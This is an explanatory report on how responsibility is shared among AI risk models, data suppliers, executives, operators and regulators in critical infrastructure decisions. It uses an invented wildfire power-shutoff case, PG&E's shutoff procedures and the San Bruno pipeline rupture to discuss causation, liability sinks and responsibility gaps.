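# Distributing responsibility between AI systems, operators and institutions in critical infrastructure decisions

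## What responsibility means when AI, operators and institutions decide together

Electricity utilities, water companies, dam operators and transport agencies increasingly make safety decisions with the help of AI systems that estimate risk from satellite images, weather data and maps of equipment. Engineers build these systems, suppliers provide the data, managers decide how much risk to accept, an operator acts, and a regulator sets rules for all of them. Distributing responsibility among them means settling beforehand who must do what to keep the decision safe, and afterwards who must explain it, pay for it or take the blame if it goes wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have all worked on this problem, often using the word "responsibility" for different things.

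On a dry, windy day, a hypothetical electricity utility must decide by evening whether to deliberately cut power to one circuit (a power shutoff) because a damaged line could start a wildfire. A machine-learning model has estimated the fire risk, and management has set a decision threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the utility's procedure recommends a shutoff. The company's meteorologist has made his own forecast. The duty manager has the authority to switch off the circuit, but a regulator's rule limits when she may do so. Either choice can hurt people, since keeping the power on may lead to a fire and cutting it leaves some households without the pumps or medical equipment they depend on.

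### How far AI has entered infrastructure

Geospatial AI is machine learning applied to data tied to places, such as satellite images, weather fields and maps of assets. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers life or essential services, such as power, water, transport and dams. The American definition is similar, and private companies make up 80 percent of US infrastructure owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. Most infrastructure decisions therefore fall to firms that answer to public regulators.

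Power utilities combine satellite imagery, weather forecasts and vegetation data to find the equipment most at risk before a storm, as the trade magazine T&D World reports in *Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. Water operators use AI to forecast demand and predict which equipment needs maintenance. For transport, HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* lists coordinating traffic flows and predicting disruptions. The water and transport uses are AI in the broad sense, and become geospatial when their inputs include data such as rainfall fields or road maps.

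Geo Week News' *Beyond the Edge of the Known Map* (2026) reports that speakers at a 2026 industry conference in London called a new kind of map "decision layers". These are datasets with built-in machine learning, designed to support one high-stakes choice and sometimes to recommend what to choose. This matters for responsibility because the reader of a map of dry grass makes the whole judgement, but when software adds a recommended action, whoever chose the training data and the threshold has made part of it.

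Nobody has a good count of how much AI is in daily use in critical infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that American infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core operations and that adoption is moving faster than the safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they are still struggling with. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in. They base these claims on precedent and expert judgement, which indicate the direction of change more than its extent.

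The British evidence explains why the measurement is missing. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* finds limited visibility of where operators have deployed AI and how dependent on it they have become. It describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, to build a monitoring framework using detailed evidence from energy and water. The framework separates how exposed an organisation is to AI, where the fragility comes from, and how mature its safeguards are. For the invented utility, these would be how much the shutoff decision depends on the model, whether a single vendor or lost staff skills make that risky, and whether the duty manager could still decide well if the model went down. The project has no results yet.

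The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities in April 2026. T&D World reports that all of them were piloting or deploying traditional AI, but only 10 percent claimed high maturity in both AI and geospatial technology. The executives were rating their own companies, and "piloting or deploying" covers both a trial in one district and routine use. Only 3 percent had fully integrated their resilience planning across departments, so at most of these utilities the people responsible for the AI model, the maps and the switches probably work in separate departments.

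### Senses of one word

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that "responsibility" has several meanings. In the version quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because of his position. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. The doctors found him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was of sound mind. *Hart on Responsibility* gives Hart's own four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility.

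Later writers on AI have adapted the list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), by computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at York, drops capacity, on the assumption that the people involved are of sound mind, and treats moral responsibility as a separate sense. Most of the conditions below come from that paper. Accountability is a separate concept alongside the four senses.

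| Sense | When a person or organisation has it |
|---|---|
| Role responsibility | A task or duty attaches to their position. |
| Causal responsibility | They contributed to the outcome as one of its causes. |
| Moral responsibility | They helped cause the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and knew or could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. To deserve blame they must also have fallen short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. |
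| Legal liability | The law binds them to pay, comply or undergo punishment. Negligence, the commonest route in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. |
| Accountability | They must explain their conduct to someone entitled to judge it. |

Porter and colleagues use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean deserving blame or a demand for an apology. The wider meaning is more useful for a utility, because it has to explain many decisions that nobody thinks were wrong.

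Causal responsibility looks like the simplest of the five, but it needs the most care. On the everyday test, a person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without what they did. Suppose the circuit stays live and a fire starts, and that the model's low risk estimate and the meteorologist's mild forecast would each, alone, have persuaded the duty manager to leave the power on. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the fire, so the everyday test absurdly counts neither as a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set) test instead. On this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The low estimate passes because it was enough for the fire when combined with the manager's trust in it, the dry grass and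 the damaged line, and those other conditions would not have been enough without it. The forecast passes by the same reasoning. The test does not single out one main cause, so it also counts the wind, the executive who approved the threshold and perhaps the regulator who wrote the rule.

A person can therefore easily be a cause of an outcome, and most of the interesting cases involve people who have one kind of responsibility but lack another. A meteorologist whose careful forecast turned out wrong helped cause the fire but deserves no blame, since he could not reasonably have foreseen the wind. The executive who approved the threshold has no part in the evening's switching, yet she may bear moral responsibility if she had good reason to think the threshold too high. A duty manager who ignores the risk screen all evening while nothing burns has failed in her role, but nobody can sue her for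 negligence because no harm resulted. If she cuts the power and is right to do so, she is still accountable, and the customers who lost power can fairly expect her or her employer to explain the decision.

The company's position is an exception to the York group's scheme, which lists causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same team, points out that the law can also hold an employer vicariously responsible, meaning liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it.

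An AI model can cause an outcome and have a task, but it has no legal or moral responsibility. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot have moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by pointing to its lack of sentience or understanding. Someone who rejected all of these reasons would have to reopen the question, but the conclusion is secure enough for a utility to rely on in practice. Saying "the model decided" may correctly explain what caused an outcome, but it never identifies who should have done better.

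### Before the harm and after it

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, and backward-looking responsibility means answering for harm that has happened. Role responsibility is mostly forward-looking. Legal liability in the York scheme is backward-looking because it requires an actual harm, and most talk of moral blame is backward-looking too. Ordinary speech uses the same word for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that saying a country has a "moral responsibility" to help another names an obligation, whereas the entry itself is about whether others may properly hold a person to account for what they did. Failing in a forward-looking duty is usually what justifies blame later. If nobody gave the duty manager the job of comparing the model's estimate with the meteorologist's forecast, it is hard to blame her for not doing it.

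Different kinds of responsibility can also conflict. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on responsible innovation, takes it as evident that blaming people for product failures makes them less willing to learn from defects and take on future duties. NHS England has a similar worry, and its guidance tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid even the word "cause" because it sounds like blame. Porter and colleagues think this gives up too much. They argue that causation is only one of several conditions for blame, so investigators who keep that in mind can trace causes without blaming anyone. Their reasoning is logically sound, but it may not reassure a duty manager named in the causal diagram.

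### Too many hands, or only one

Backward-looking responsibility faces a difficulty older than machine learning, which Thompson (1980), a political theorist writing about government, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible", in a line quoted by Braham and van Hees. His later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), also covers oil companies and banks, and explains why the two obvious remedies fail. Blaming only individuals means punishing some for what they could not have prevented, while blaming only the organisation makes everyone in it equally guilty or equally excused. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it clears the duty manager because any colleague on shift would have followed the model, it clears each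 colleague too, and nobody can be held responsible. Even so, he concedes that when every excuse has failed, the individual faults added together may still seem small compared with the damage.

Braham and van Hees distinguish cases where nobody is responsible for the outcome from cases of what they call fragmentation, where several people are each responsible for a different feature of it. The shutoff case will more often be fragmented. The data supplier would be responsible for an outdated vegetation map and the manager for not questioning a strange estimate, but nobody would be responsible for the fire as a whole.

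Thompson proposes naming particular people as overseers of the organisation's structure, with a duty to find and correct its faults. If they neglect this duty, they can be blamed for it even when many people contribute to the next disaster. Overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, but he admits that these requirements conflict, since the best inside knowledge tends to come from friends inside. He also admits that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. He would still hold individuals responsible in some cases. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame anyone by name, and he thinks that made its report a poorer guide for later officials. For a utility, the case for an overseer seems strong, since thresholds, data contracts and shift rules tend to stay in place after the people who chose them have left.

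Blame can also be wrongly concentrated on one person. A liability sink is a person, usually the operator, who takes the blame for the outputs of a system they did not create or control. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who receives an AI recommendation and can only accept it or decide without it. If the patient is harmed, English law makes the doctor the easiest person to sue. A negligence claim against a professional is familiar and fairly cheap, while a claim against the developer means proving a defect in opaque software, under a 1987 product liability statute that appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. The employer usually pays, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault. Porter and colleagues give a criminal example. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg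 in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver, who had been negligent, carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

The duty manager is in much the same position as the doctor, with authority over the switch but little view of how the estimate was produced. The legal half of the argument applies less well here, because it rests on English medical claims, and people who lose their homes to a wildfire may well sue the company that owned the line rather than her. The other half doesn't depend on who pays. Colleagues, newspapers and an internal inquiry can all blame the last person involved in the decision, because her failure to step in is the easiest one to see. Lawton and colleagues propose changing the software's design as well as the law, so that it shows the predicted effects of each option without recommending one. Here, the manager would see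 the likely consequences of cutting the power beside those of leaving it on. They don't claim this would remove her liability, only that people can more comfortably accept liability for a decision they understood and actually made.

### The order of the work

Sharing out responsibility for a decision like this one takes several steps, which are hard to reorder. The utility first maps the decision chain, the sequence of people, organisations, data and models that leads from measurement to action. It can then use the map to find where responsibility might go missing, including any responsibility gap, where harm threatens and no one could fittingly answer for it. Next, it works back from the hazards to the duties somebody has to carry, and assigns each duty to a position. Tests then check whether the people in those positions can do what the allocation asks of them, because a duty to overrule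 the model achieves little if nobody on shift has the time or information to do it. Law, regulation and contract can then fix an allocation that has passed the tests. Some harm will still happen, so the last step is to answer for it.

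## Mapping who and what shapes the decision

The duty manager acts near the end of the decision chain, so a map of the chain has to show who supplied what before the choice reached her. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for northern and central California, has published enough about its power shutoffs to show how a real chain works. Its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026), which the company had to file with the state regulator, describes how it came to cut power to 4,583 customers on 17 and 18 May 2026.

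### From the weather station to a risk score

PG&E's 1,637 weather stations send in more than 200,000 observations a day, according to *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026), a set of slides from the company's meteorologists. Satellite data give the height and canopy cover of trees that could strike a line, and the past fire detections that PG&E uses to train its fire model. Maps show how steep the land is and whether the fuel on it is grass, shrubs, timber or buildings. The company's asset records give the age of its poles and the faults that inspectors have reported but crews have not yet repaired.

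A weather model then forecasts conditions hour by hour, up to 129 hours ahead. It is a numerical simulation of the atmosphere on a 2-kilometre grid, and PG&E uses machine learning to refine its output for single weather stations and for cells of 0.7 square kilometres. Other machine-learned models estimate how much moisture remains in live and dead plants, as PG&E's chief executive, Poppe (2021), explained in a letter to the regulator. Three more produce the probabilities that matter most for a shutoff:

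- The outage model estimates the chance that a line will fail in a given cell and hour. PG&E trained it on about 650,000 outages since 2008.
- The ignition model estimates the chance that such a failure starts a fire.
- The Fire Potential Index estimates the chance that a fire, once started, becomes large or catastrophic.

PG&E multiplies the three probabilities. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the invented utility does the same. Its models estimate a 10 percent chance that the damaged circuit fails this evening, a 6 percent chance that a failure starts a fire, and a 50 percent chance that the fire becomes catastrophic, which gives an estimated risk of 0.3 percent. An error in any of the three changes the result by the same proportion. If the tree data are out of date and the true chance of failure is 20 percent, the true risk is 0.6 percent, even though the other two models are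 right.

PG&E also sends its weather and fuel data each day to an outside company, Technosylva, which runs over 100 million simulations of how fires would spread. The utility therefore estimates the likelihood of a fire largely in-house, but depends on Technosylva for much of its estimate of how severe a fire could be.

### From the score to the switch

For local distribution lines, PG&E turns these estimates into a recommendation with published cut-offs. A location qualifies only if it meets every minimum condition. These include sustained wind above 19 miles per hour, relative humidity below 30 percent, a satellite index of plant greenness below 0.36, and a Fire Potential Index above 0.20. It must then meet at least one of three further tests:

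- The combined fire probability exceeds a set score.
- Simulated fires there spread faster than about 600 metres an hour, with flames over 3 metres long.
- Inspectors have reported dangerous trees or equipment that crews have not yet dealt with.

The simulation test allows a shutoff even where a line is unlikely to fail, if a fire there would be extreme. PG&E also sets a minimum size for an event, requiring more than 140 cells, or nearly 100 square kilometres in all, to meet the criteria.

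PG&E's staff chose all of these cut-offs, and none is machine-learned. They ran the models over about 30 years of past weather and compared the historical fires each setting would have caught with how often it would have cut the power, and to how many customers. That comparison is partly a value judgement, since weather data cannot show how many blackouts a prevented fire is worth.

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Annex to the Company Emergency Response Plan* (2024) gives an officer-in-charge the final decision on whether to cut power. The company created the position so that a senior manager would be accountable for that decision. The officer is never obliged to cut power because of a score. A lead meteorologist compares the company's models with federal fire-weather warnings, outside forecasts and live readings, and summarises them for the officer. The officer approves the final list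 of circuits, and an emergency commander carries out the order. If the weather changes, the officer may let the commander adjust the list.

Software then uses the company's digital map of the grid to trace which transformers and customers depend on each line and which devices can safely isolate it. Control-centre staff work from that plan. The invented utility is smaller, so its duty manager fills the roles of both officer-in-charge and commander.

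In May 2026 the process took four days. PG&E's meteorologists saw the first signs of dry north winds on 13 May and widened the area at risk on 15 May. The company decided to shut off power at 05:40 on 17 May, citing wind, low humidity, fire simulations and live reports of several fires. The shutoff affected 232 customers enrolled in a programme for people with medical needs, and 24 of the customers who lost power had received no warning.

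Crews who patrolled the de-energized lines found a broken crossarm, a broken insulator, a detached ground wire and a balloon caught on a line. PG&E's report simulates the fire each might have caused. The simulations assume an ignition, so they cannot show that one would have happened. Shutoffs are generally hard to judge because a prevented fire looks the same afterwards as one that was never going to start.

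The electrical engineers Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania argue that shutoff decisions often lack transparency and consistency, and they tried to model utilities' behaviour from reports like this one. PG&E's published cut-offs make its decisions somewhat more transparent. Consistency is harder to judge because the last step depends on one officer's discretion.

### What the threshold has already decided

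The invented utility's circuit serves 8,000 customers, and 120 of them depend on medical equipment at home. In this illustration a shutoff costs $4 million in total, and a catastrophic fire costs $2 billion. If cutting the power fully prevents the fire, it pays to cut whenever the expected loss from the fire is greater than the cost of the shutoff. Writing *p* for the probability that the circuit causes the fire if it stays live:

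*p* × $2 billion > $4 million, so *p* > 0.2%

This evening the models estimate *p* at 0.3 percent. The expected loss from leaving the power on is $6 million, which exceeds $4 million, so the procedure recommends a shutoff. The next table changes one value at a time while keeping the weather, maps and score the same. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Cost of shutoff | Cost of fire | Break-even probability | Recommendation at 0.3% |
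|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $2 billion | 0.2% | Cut the power |
| Fire loss halved | $4 million | $1 billion | 0.4% | Leave it on |
| Harm to each medical customer priced $25,000 higher | $7 million | $2 billion | 0.35% | Leave it on |
| Shutoff removes only 60% of the fire risk | $4 million | $2 billion | 0.33% | Leave it on |

The last row could apply if, for example, households running generators might start a fire themselves. The row on medical customers shows a limit of the method, because putting a higher price on the harm a shutoff does to them leaves them exposed to the fire instead. If the utility could remove the extra harm by lending each of the 120 homes a battery, at $5,000 per home, the shutoff would cost $4.6 million, the break-even probability would be 0.23 percent, and the recommendation would return to cutting the power. The formula cannot suggest lending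 batteries, so someone has to think of it, preferably before the fire season.

PG&E uses a ratio in a similar way, dividing the risk score for wildfire by the risk score for the shutoff, so that a result above one supports cutting the power. All 31 circuits passed in May 2026. The ratio depends on many earlier choices:

- The regulator's framework specifies how consequences enter the calculation.
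- PG&E estimates deaths from lost power using earlier blackouts, including the one in the north-eastern United States in 2003.
- It estimates deaths and burnt buildings from the largest impacts in the fire simulations.
- Its scale is non-linear, to reflect a focus on rare disasters.
- Customers at greater risk from an outage, such as those with medical needs, count for more through an adjustment factor. In the formulas PG&E lists, the factor multiplies the lost hours and the financial cost but does not appear in the estimate of deaths.

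PG&E's list of inputs to the ratio also omits the probability that a line starts a fire, which the company assesses earlier, when it selects circuits. If the ratio does leave it out, the tool compares a worst-case fire with a nearly certain outage, which favours the shutoff almost automatically. With the invented utility's numbers, including the probability would lower the ratio from 500 to 1.5. Even when the ratio is below one, the meteorologist may still recommend a shutoff, reasoning that an eight-hour simulation can understate the damage.

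Whoever sets these values has therefore made much of the decision before the duty manager comes on shift. She can still question the forecast, narrow the area or wait an hour, but she cannot reasonably reconsider the value assigned to losing a town to fire during her shift.

### Errors that come with maps

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, which uses geospatial AI models to assess development projects, warns that these models can fail in subtle and often silent ways. The duty manager is rarely the person best placed to notice these failures, so the map of the decision chain should show who is.

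One common failure comes from using a model in a region unlike the one it was trained on. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (Li and Knoblauch, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned the shapes of buildings in American or European cities and will foreseeably miss informal settlements in sub-Saharan Africa. Shutoffs face a similar problem as fire planning spreads. Forecasting companies told the trade magazine POWER that demand is growing in places such as the Carolinas, New Jersey and Georgia. A model fitted to California's dry grass may score the risk in an eastern pine forest wrongly, and the score will look just as precise. The developer knows where the training data came from and the utility's fire scientists know the local vegetation, so they can catch this error together if the developer discloses the training area.

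Testing can hide the problem. Nearby places resemble each other, so a model tested on points beside its training points can do well by largely copying the neighbouring values. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton et al., 2020) demonstrated this with an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. The model seemed to predict more than half of the variation in forest biomass under the usual random split, but almost none when tested on areas well away from the training data. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux et al., 2021) replied that tests on distant areas can make a map look worse than it is. The right test depends on the use. A utility that buys a model from another state needs to know how the model performs far from its training data, and can ask the developer for results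 from whole regions left out of training.

PG&E reports that its outage model has an average AUROC of 0.72 across the causes of outages, and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. An average of 0.72 means that, for a typical cause, the model scores a randomly chosen hour with an outage above a randomly chosen hour without one 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. PG&E does not explain in its slides how it chose the test cases. More importantly for the threshold, AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Doubling every probability would leave the AUROC unchanged, but for the invented circuit it would turn a true risk of 0.15 percent into an estimate of 0.3 percent and a decision to leave the power on into a shutoff. A buyer should therefore also ask the developer to show that, among the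 hours given a 1 percent chance of an outage, about 1 percent had one.

Coarse resolution causes a different kind of error, because a grid square 2 or 3 kilometres wide can average out the wind in a narrow canyon. Companies that sell finer forecasts emphasize this problem. One told POWER that public forecasts for storms near Houston in May 2025 called for widespread gusts of 30 to 40 miles per hour and isolated gusts up to 60, while its own model marked the corridor where gusts later reached 60 to 70. An example chosen by the seller shows little about how often its model is wrong, and a finer grid is not necessarily more accurate. The meteorologist can check either kind of forecast against weather stations, and PG&E also sends observers to watch the wind at the lines.

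Maps can also be out of date, or use categories that don't suit the purpose. Trees grow and crews fell them after the satellite has passed, and the crews are the people most likely to know. Fuel maps have a less obvious fault. POWER reports that most models of fire spread rely on a federal dataset that classes towns as land that cannot burn, so they show little or no fire spreading through streets. Fires did spread that way in Lahaina in 2023 and Los Angeles in 2025. In the invented utility's calculation, such a map would shrink the estimated fire loss, and halving that loss was enough to reverse the recommendation. Technosylva says it has built its own fuel data for towns. A map's supplier knows how it defined its categories and when it last updated them, so it should be the first to warn customers, but a local fire chief could probably spot the error at a glance.

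The newest problem is that language models invent places. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026) reviews systems that let people query maps in ordinary language. It cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4V, then a leading model, described a walking route wrongly in all of about 25 trials. *From Perception to Action* (Felicia, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a survey by staff of a spatial AI company, also reports that navigation agents make up paths.

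Newer evidence is more mixed. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI could locate disaster photographs that volunteers had already mapped. The image-matching system ranked the correct place first in 40.9 percent of cases, with yearly rates between 25 and 65 percent. The study also examined the geographic reasoning of two vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, and the better one agreed with the human reading 67 percent of the time. These were fairly small open models, and GPT-4V is several generations old, so the error rates probably overstate how often the best current systems fail.

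None of the models described for PG&E's shutoffs is a language model, but a utility might well use one to summarise field reports. The summary could place a fallen branch on the wrong circuit with no sign of uncertainty. The simplest protection is to require every location to match an entry in the asset records and to have a crew confirm it. The matching is reliable only if the records are accurate.

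### A wrong entry in the pipe records

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E natural gas pipeline ruptured under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2011 as *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire*. PG&E's digital map of its pipelines listed the ruptured section as seamless, with no lengthwise weld, but workers had built it in 1956 from short pieces with lengthwise welds, some of them badly defective.

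No AI was involved, but the mistake spread as a bad input spreads through a model. PG&E used its records to judge which pipes were dangerous and how to inspect them. Because the records listed the pipe as seamless, the company inspected the line with a method suited to external corrosion, which could not detect a faulty weld. The entry was also harder to question than a blank would have been, because it looked like an established fact. The Board concluded that much of the company's information about the line was still assumed, unknown or wrong.

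The duty to check lay first with PG&E. The Board blamed the company's poor quality control in 1956, which allowed a pipe with a visible flaw to be installed, and its later safety programme, which failed to find the flaw. The Board also criticised the regulators: California's utilities commission, which now receives PG&E's shutoff reports, had not detected the programme's weaknesses, and state and federal rules had exempted older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have exposed the defect. Control-room staff could not have seen a bad weld on their screens, and closer attention that evening would not have corrected the record.

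A shutoff depends on records in the same way. If the grid map connects a street to the wrong switch, the duty manager may cut power to the wrong homes and leave the dangerous line live. The records team and the inspectors can prevent this. Judging by San Bruno, they should record where each entry came from and whether anyone has checked it against the equipment, so that developers and managers can tell a measurement from an assumption.

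### What the ethics reviews cover

Researchers have begun to review the ethics of geospatial AI (GeoAI), but they cover bad data much more fully than who must answer for it. The most useful review on accountability is *An Operational Ethical Framework for GeoAI* (2026), a systematic review of 32 policy documents and papers. One of the twelve principles it identifies is "accountability and auditability". It defines accountability as clearly identifying the responsible bodies, with records and logs that others can audit and established ways to review and remedy a decision. Logs matter in practice because a utility without them has little basis for explaining its conduct. But the definition gives no way to choose the responsible body when a data supplier, a software company and a utility have all contributed to a decision.

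Other reviews give accountability less attention. Subramanian and Jain organise the literature on language-model systems under eight issues, such as privacy, bias and explainability. Accountability isn't one of them, although they propose controls that would leave auditable records. They acknowledge that only three of their eight illustrative examples are documented cases, and that none of those three involved a language model. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group mentions accountability once, as a topic in the debate about chatbots, and concentrates on documenting data and testing models in different places.

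Li and Knoblauch also leave accountability out of their four dimensions of responsible GeoAI, but they come closest to the practical question. They want authority settled in advance, for example whether an emergency agency, a charity or an insurer is the primary owner of the data during a disaster. They also want rules for how human experts check a flood model that mistakes cloud shadows for water. Both proposals cover the people who act during the emergency but not those who chose the fuel map or the price of an outage months before, who have often had more influence on a shutoff.

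### The chain in one table

This table shows the chain for the invented utility. Other organisations can use the same columns with their own actors. The last two columns matter most, because the people who can see an error are often not the people who can correct it. For example, the duty manager who sees a strange score cannot change the model, and the developer who could change it doesn't see that evening's wind.

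| Link | Actor | What they contribute | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Weather-station team and satellite data supplier | Wind, humidity, tree cover and past fires | Faulty sensors, gaps and the age of images | Where stations stand, how often they update the data, and warnings about gaps |
| Fuel and terrain maps | Map supplier | Vegetation types, buildings and slopes | Survey dates and how the map defines each category | Categories, updates and notices to customers |
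| Asset records | Records team and inspectors | Pole ages, unrepaired faults and grid connections | Original documents and the equipment itself | Wrong entries, and labels showing which entries nobody has checked |
| Weather forecast | Forecasting team or supplier | Hourly conditions in each cell | Past forecast errors and the limits of the grid | Resolution and local corrections |
| Risk models | Developers, in-house or outside | Probabilities of failure, ignition and severe fire | Training area and test results by region | The model, its stated limits and where customers may use it |
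| Threshold | Executive who approves it | The cut-off and the costs of outages and fires | Past fires, past shutoffs and effects on customers | The values, and money for batteries or repairs |
| Rules | Regulator | Limits on shutoffs and methods for weighing risk | Reports from several utilities | The rules, and what utilities must disclose |
| Forecast review | Meteorologist | An independent judgement of the weather | Outside forecasts, live readings and field reports | The advice he gives, including disagreement with the model |
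| Decision | Duty manager | The order to cut the power or leave it on | The score, the meteorologist's advice and the customers affected | Timing and area that evening, but not the model, the maps or the prices |
| Switching | Control-room staff | The operation of the switches | The live state of the grid and its recorded connections | The switching sequence, and whether to query an order that doesn't match the grid |

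## Finding where responsibility could go missing

For more than twenty years, some philosophers have argued that machine learning can create a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame for a bad decision. If they are right, this could happen at the invented utility even though the map of its decision chain has ten actors on it. Everyone at a utility could follow the procedures and a family could still lose its home with nobody to answer for it.

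### The argument from control

The name and the argument come from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, and in this way the manufacturer passes control of it to the operator. If the machine behaves as described, the operator answers for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer does. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument can be set out in five steps:

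1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. What a learning machine does depends on what it has learned from data and from its surroundings, as well as on what its programmers wrote.
3. Its makers therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
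4. Its operators cannot do so either, because no manual can tell them what to expect, and the machine is often faster or better informed than they are.
5. So for some of what the machine does, neither its makers nor its operators are responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost to her firm. The manufacturer can reply that the lift changed its own settings after installation. Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines, so he concludes that it must change its moral practice and laws.

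Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who could not have foreseen the lift's behaviour that day might still be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings. Similarly, a utility that buys a risk model knows that some of its scores will be wrong, and the people who chose to rely on it can answer for that choice. Matthias also dismisses statistical evidence, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best does not rule out an error in any one of them. But a shutoff threshold is a policy for many lines, so statistical evidence is relevant to it. The model has to estimate accurately how often similar lines start fires, not predict whether a particular line will start one tonight, and its developer can test those estimates. Being unable to predict a single output is therefore a weaker excuse in the utility's case than in the lift's.

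Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if a weapon that selects its own targets kills civilians, neither its programmer nor the officer who deployed it could fairly be blamed, and punishing the weapon would make no sense. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, he concluded that armies should not use these weapons (also reported in Danaher, 2022, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*). The utility's model only advises, and the duty manager gives the order. Sparrow's reasoning would apply more directly if the utility let the software operate the switch.

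### A fire and a two-year-old map

We can test all these ideas on an invented failure. Later in the season, after crews have repaired the damaged line, there is another dry, windy evening. The model estimates a 3 percent chance that the circuit fails, a 6 percent chance that a failure starts a fire, and a 50 percent chance that the fire becomes catastrophic. The estimated risk of a catastrophic fire is therefore 0.09 percent, which is below the break-even value of 0.2 percent. The procedure recommends leaving the power on, and the duty manager does.

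The model takes its tree heights from a two-year-old vegetation map. Since the map was made, a stand of eucalyptus has grown tall enough to hit the line. With a current map, the model would have estimated the chance of failure at 10 percent and the total risk at 0.3 percent, and the procedure would have recommended a shutoff. A branch falls on the line and starts a fire that destroys 40 homes. These numbers are illustrative.

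Everyone involved can offer a defence. The map supplier printed the survey date in the documentation. The developer built the model to the utility's specification, which did not mention the age of maps. The executive who approved the threshold relied on the developer's tests, and the regulator has no rule about old maps. The duty manager followed the procedure, and her screen did not show a date. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes the same pattern. Designers say they only built an early framework, quality assurers say the system met its requirements, managers say they took expert advice, and lawmakers say the system was certified.

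Machine learning has little to do with this failure. Anyone who opened the file could have seen the survey date without having to predict a neural network's behaviour, and a simple formula that used the same map would have produced the same error. The older problem of many hands therefore explains why it is hard to say who is responsible for the fire, whereas Matthias's argument does not.

### Four gaps after one fire

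Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that responsibility gaps can arise in any sufficiently complex organisation, even without learning machines. They argue that AI worsens the problem of many hands by adding participants and opacity. They also argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four separate gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

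A culpability gap opens when something has gone wrong that people could have avoided, but each of them has a legitimate excuse. The duty manager's excuse is good, since nothing indicated how old the map was. The executive's is weaker, because everyone in the industry knows that trees grow, and she could have asked how often the utility replaced its maps. So somebody is probably at fault, though the fault seems small compared with the burning of 40 homes. The gap would be complete if the map had been current and the model had passed every reasonable test, but the model had still given a low score for a reason that nobody could have discovered beforehand. That case is much closer to what Matthias had in mind.

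Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if such excuses become routine, people who can expect to escape blame will have less reason to be careful, victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and the wish for a scapegoat may grow. At the utility, the most likely scapegoat is the duty manager, who would become the liability sink for a map she had never seen.

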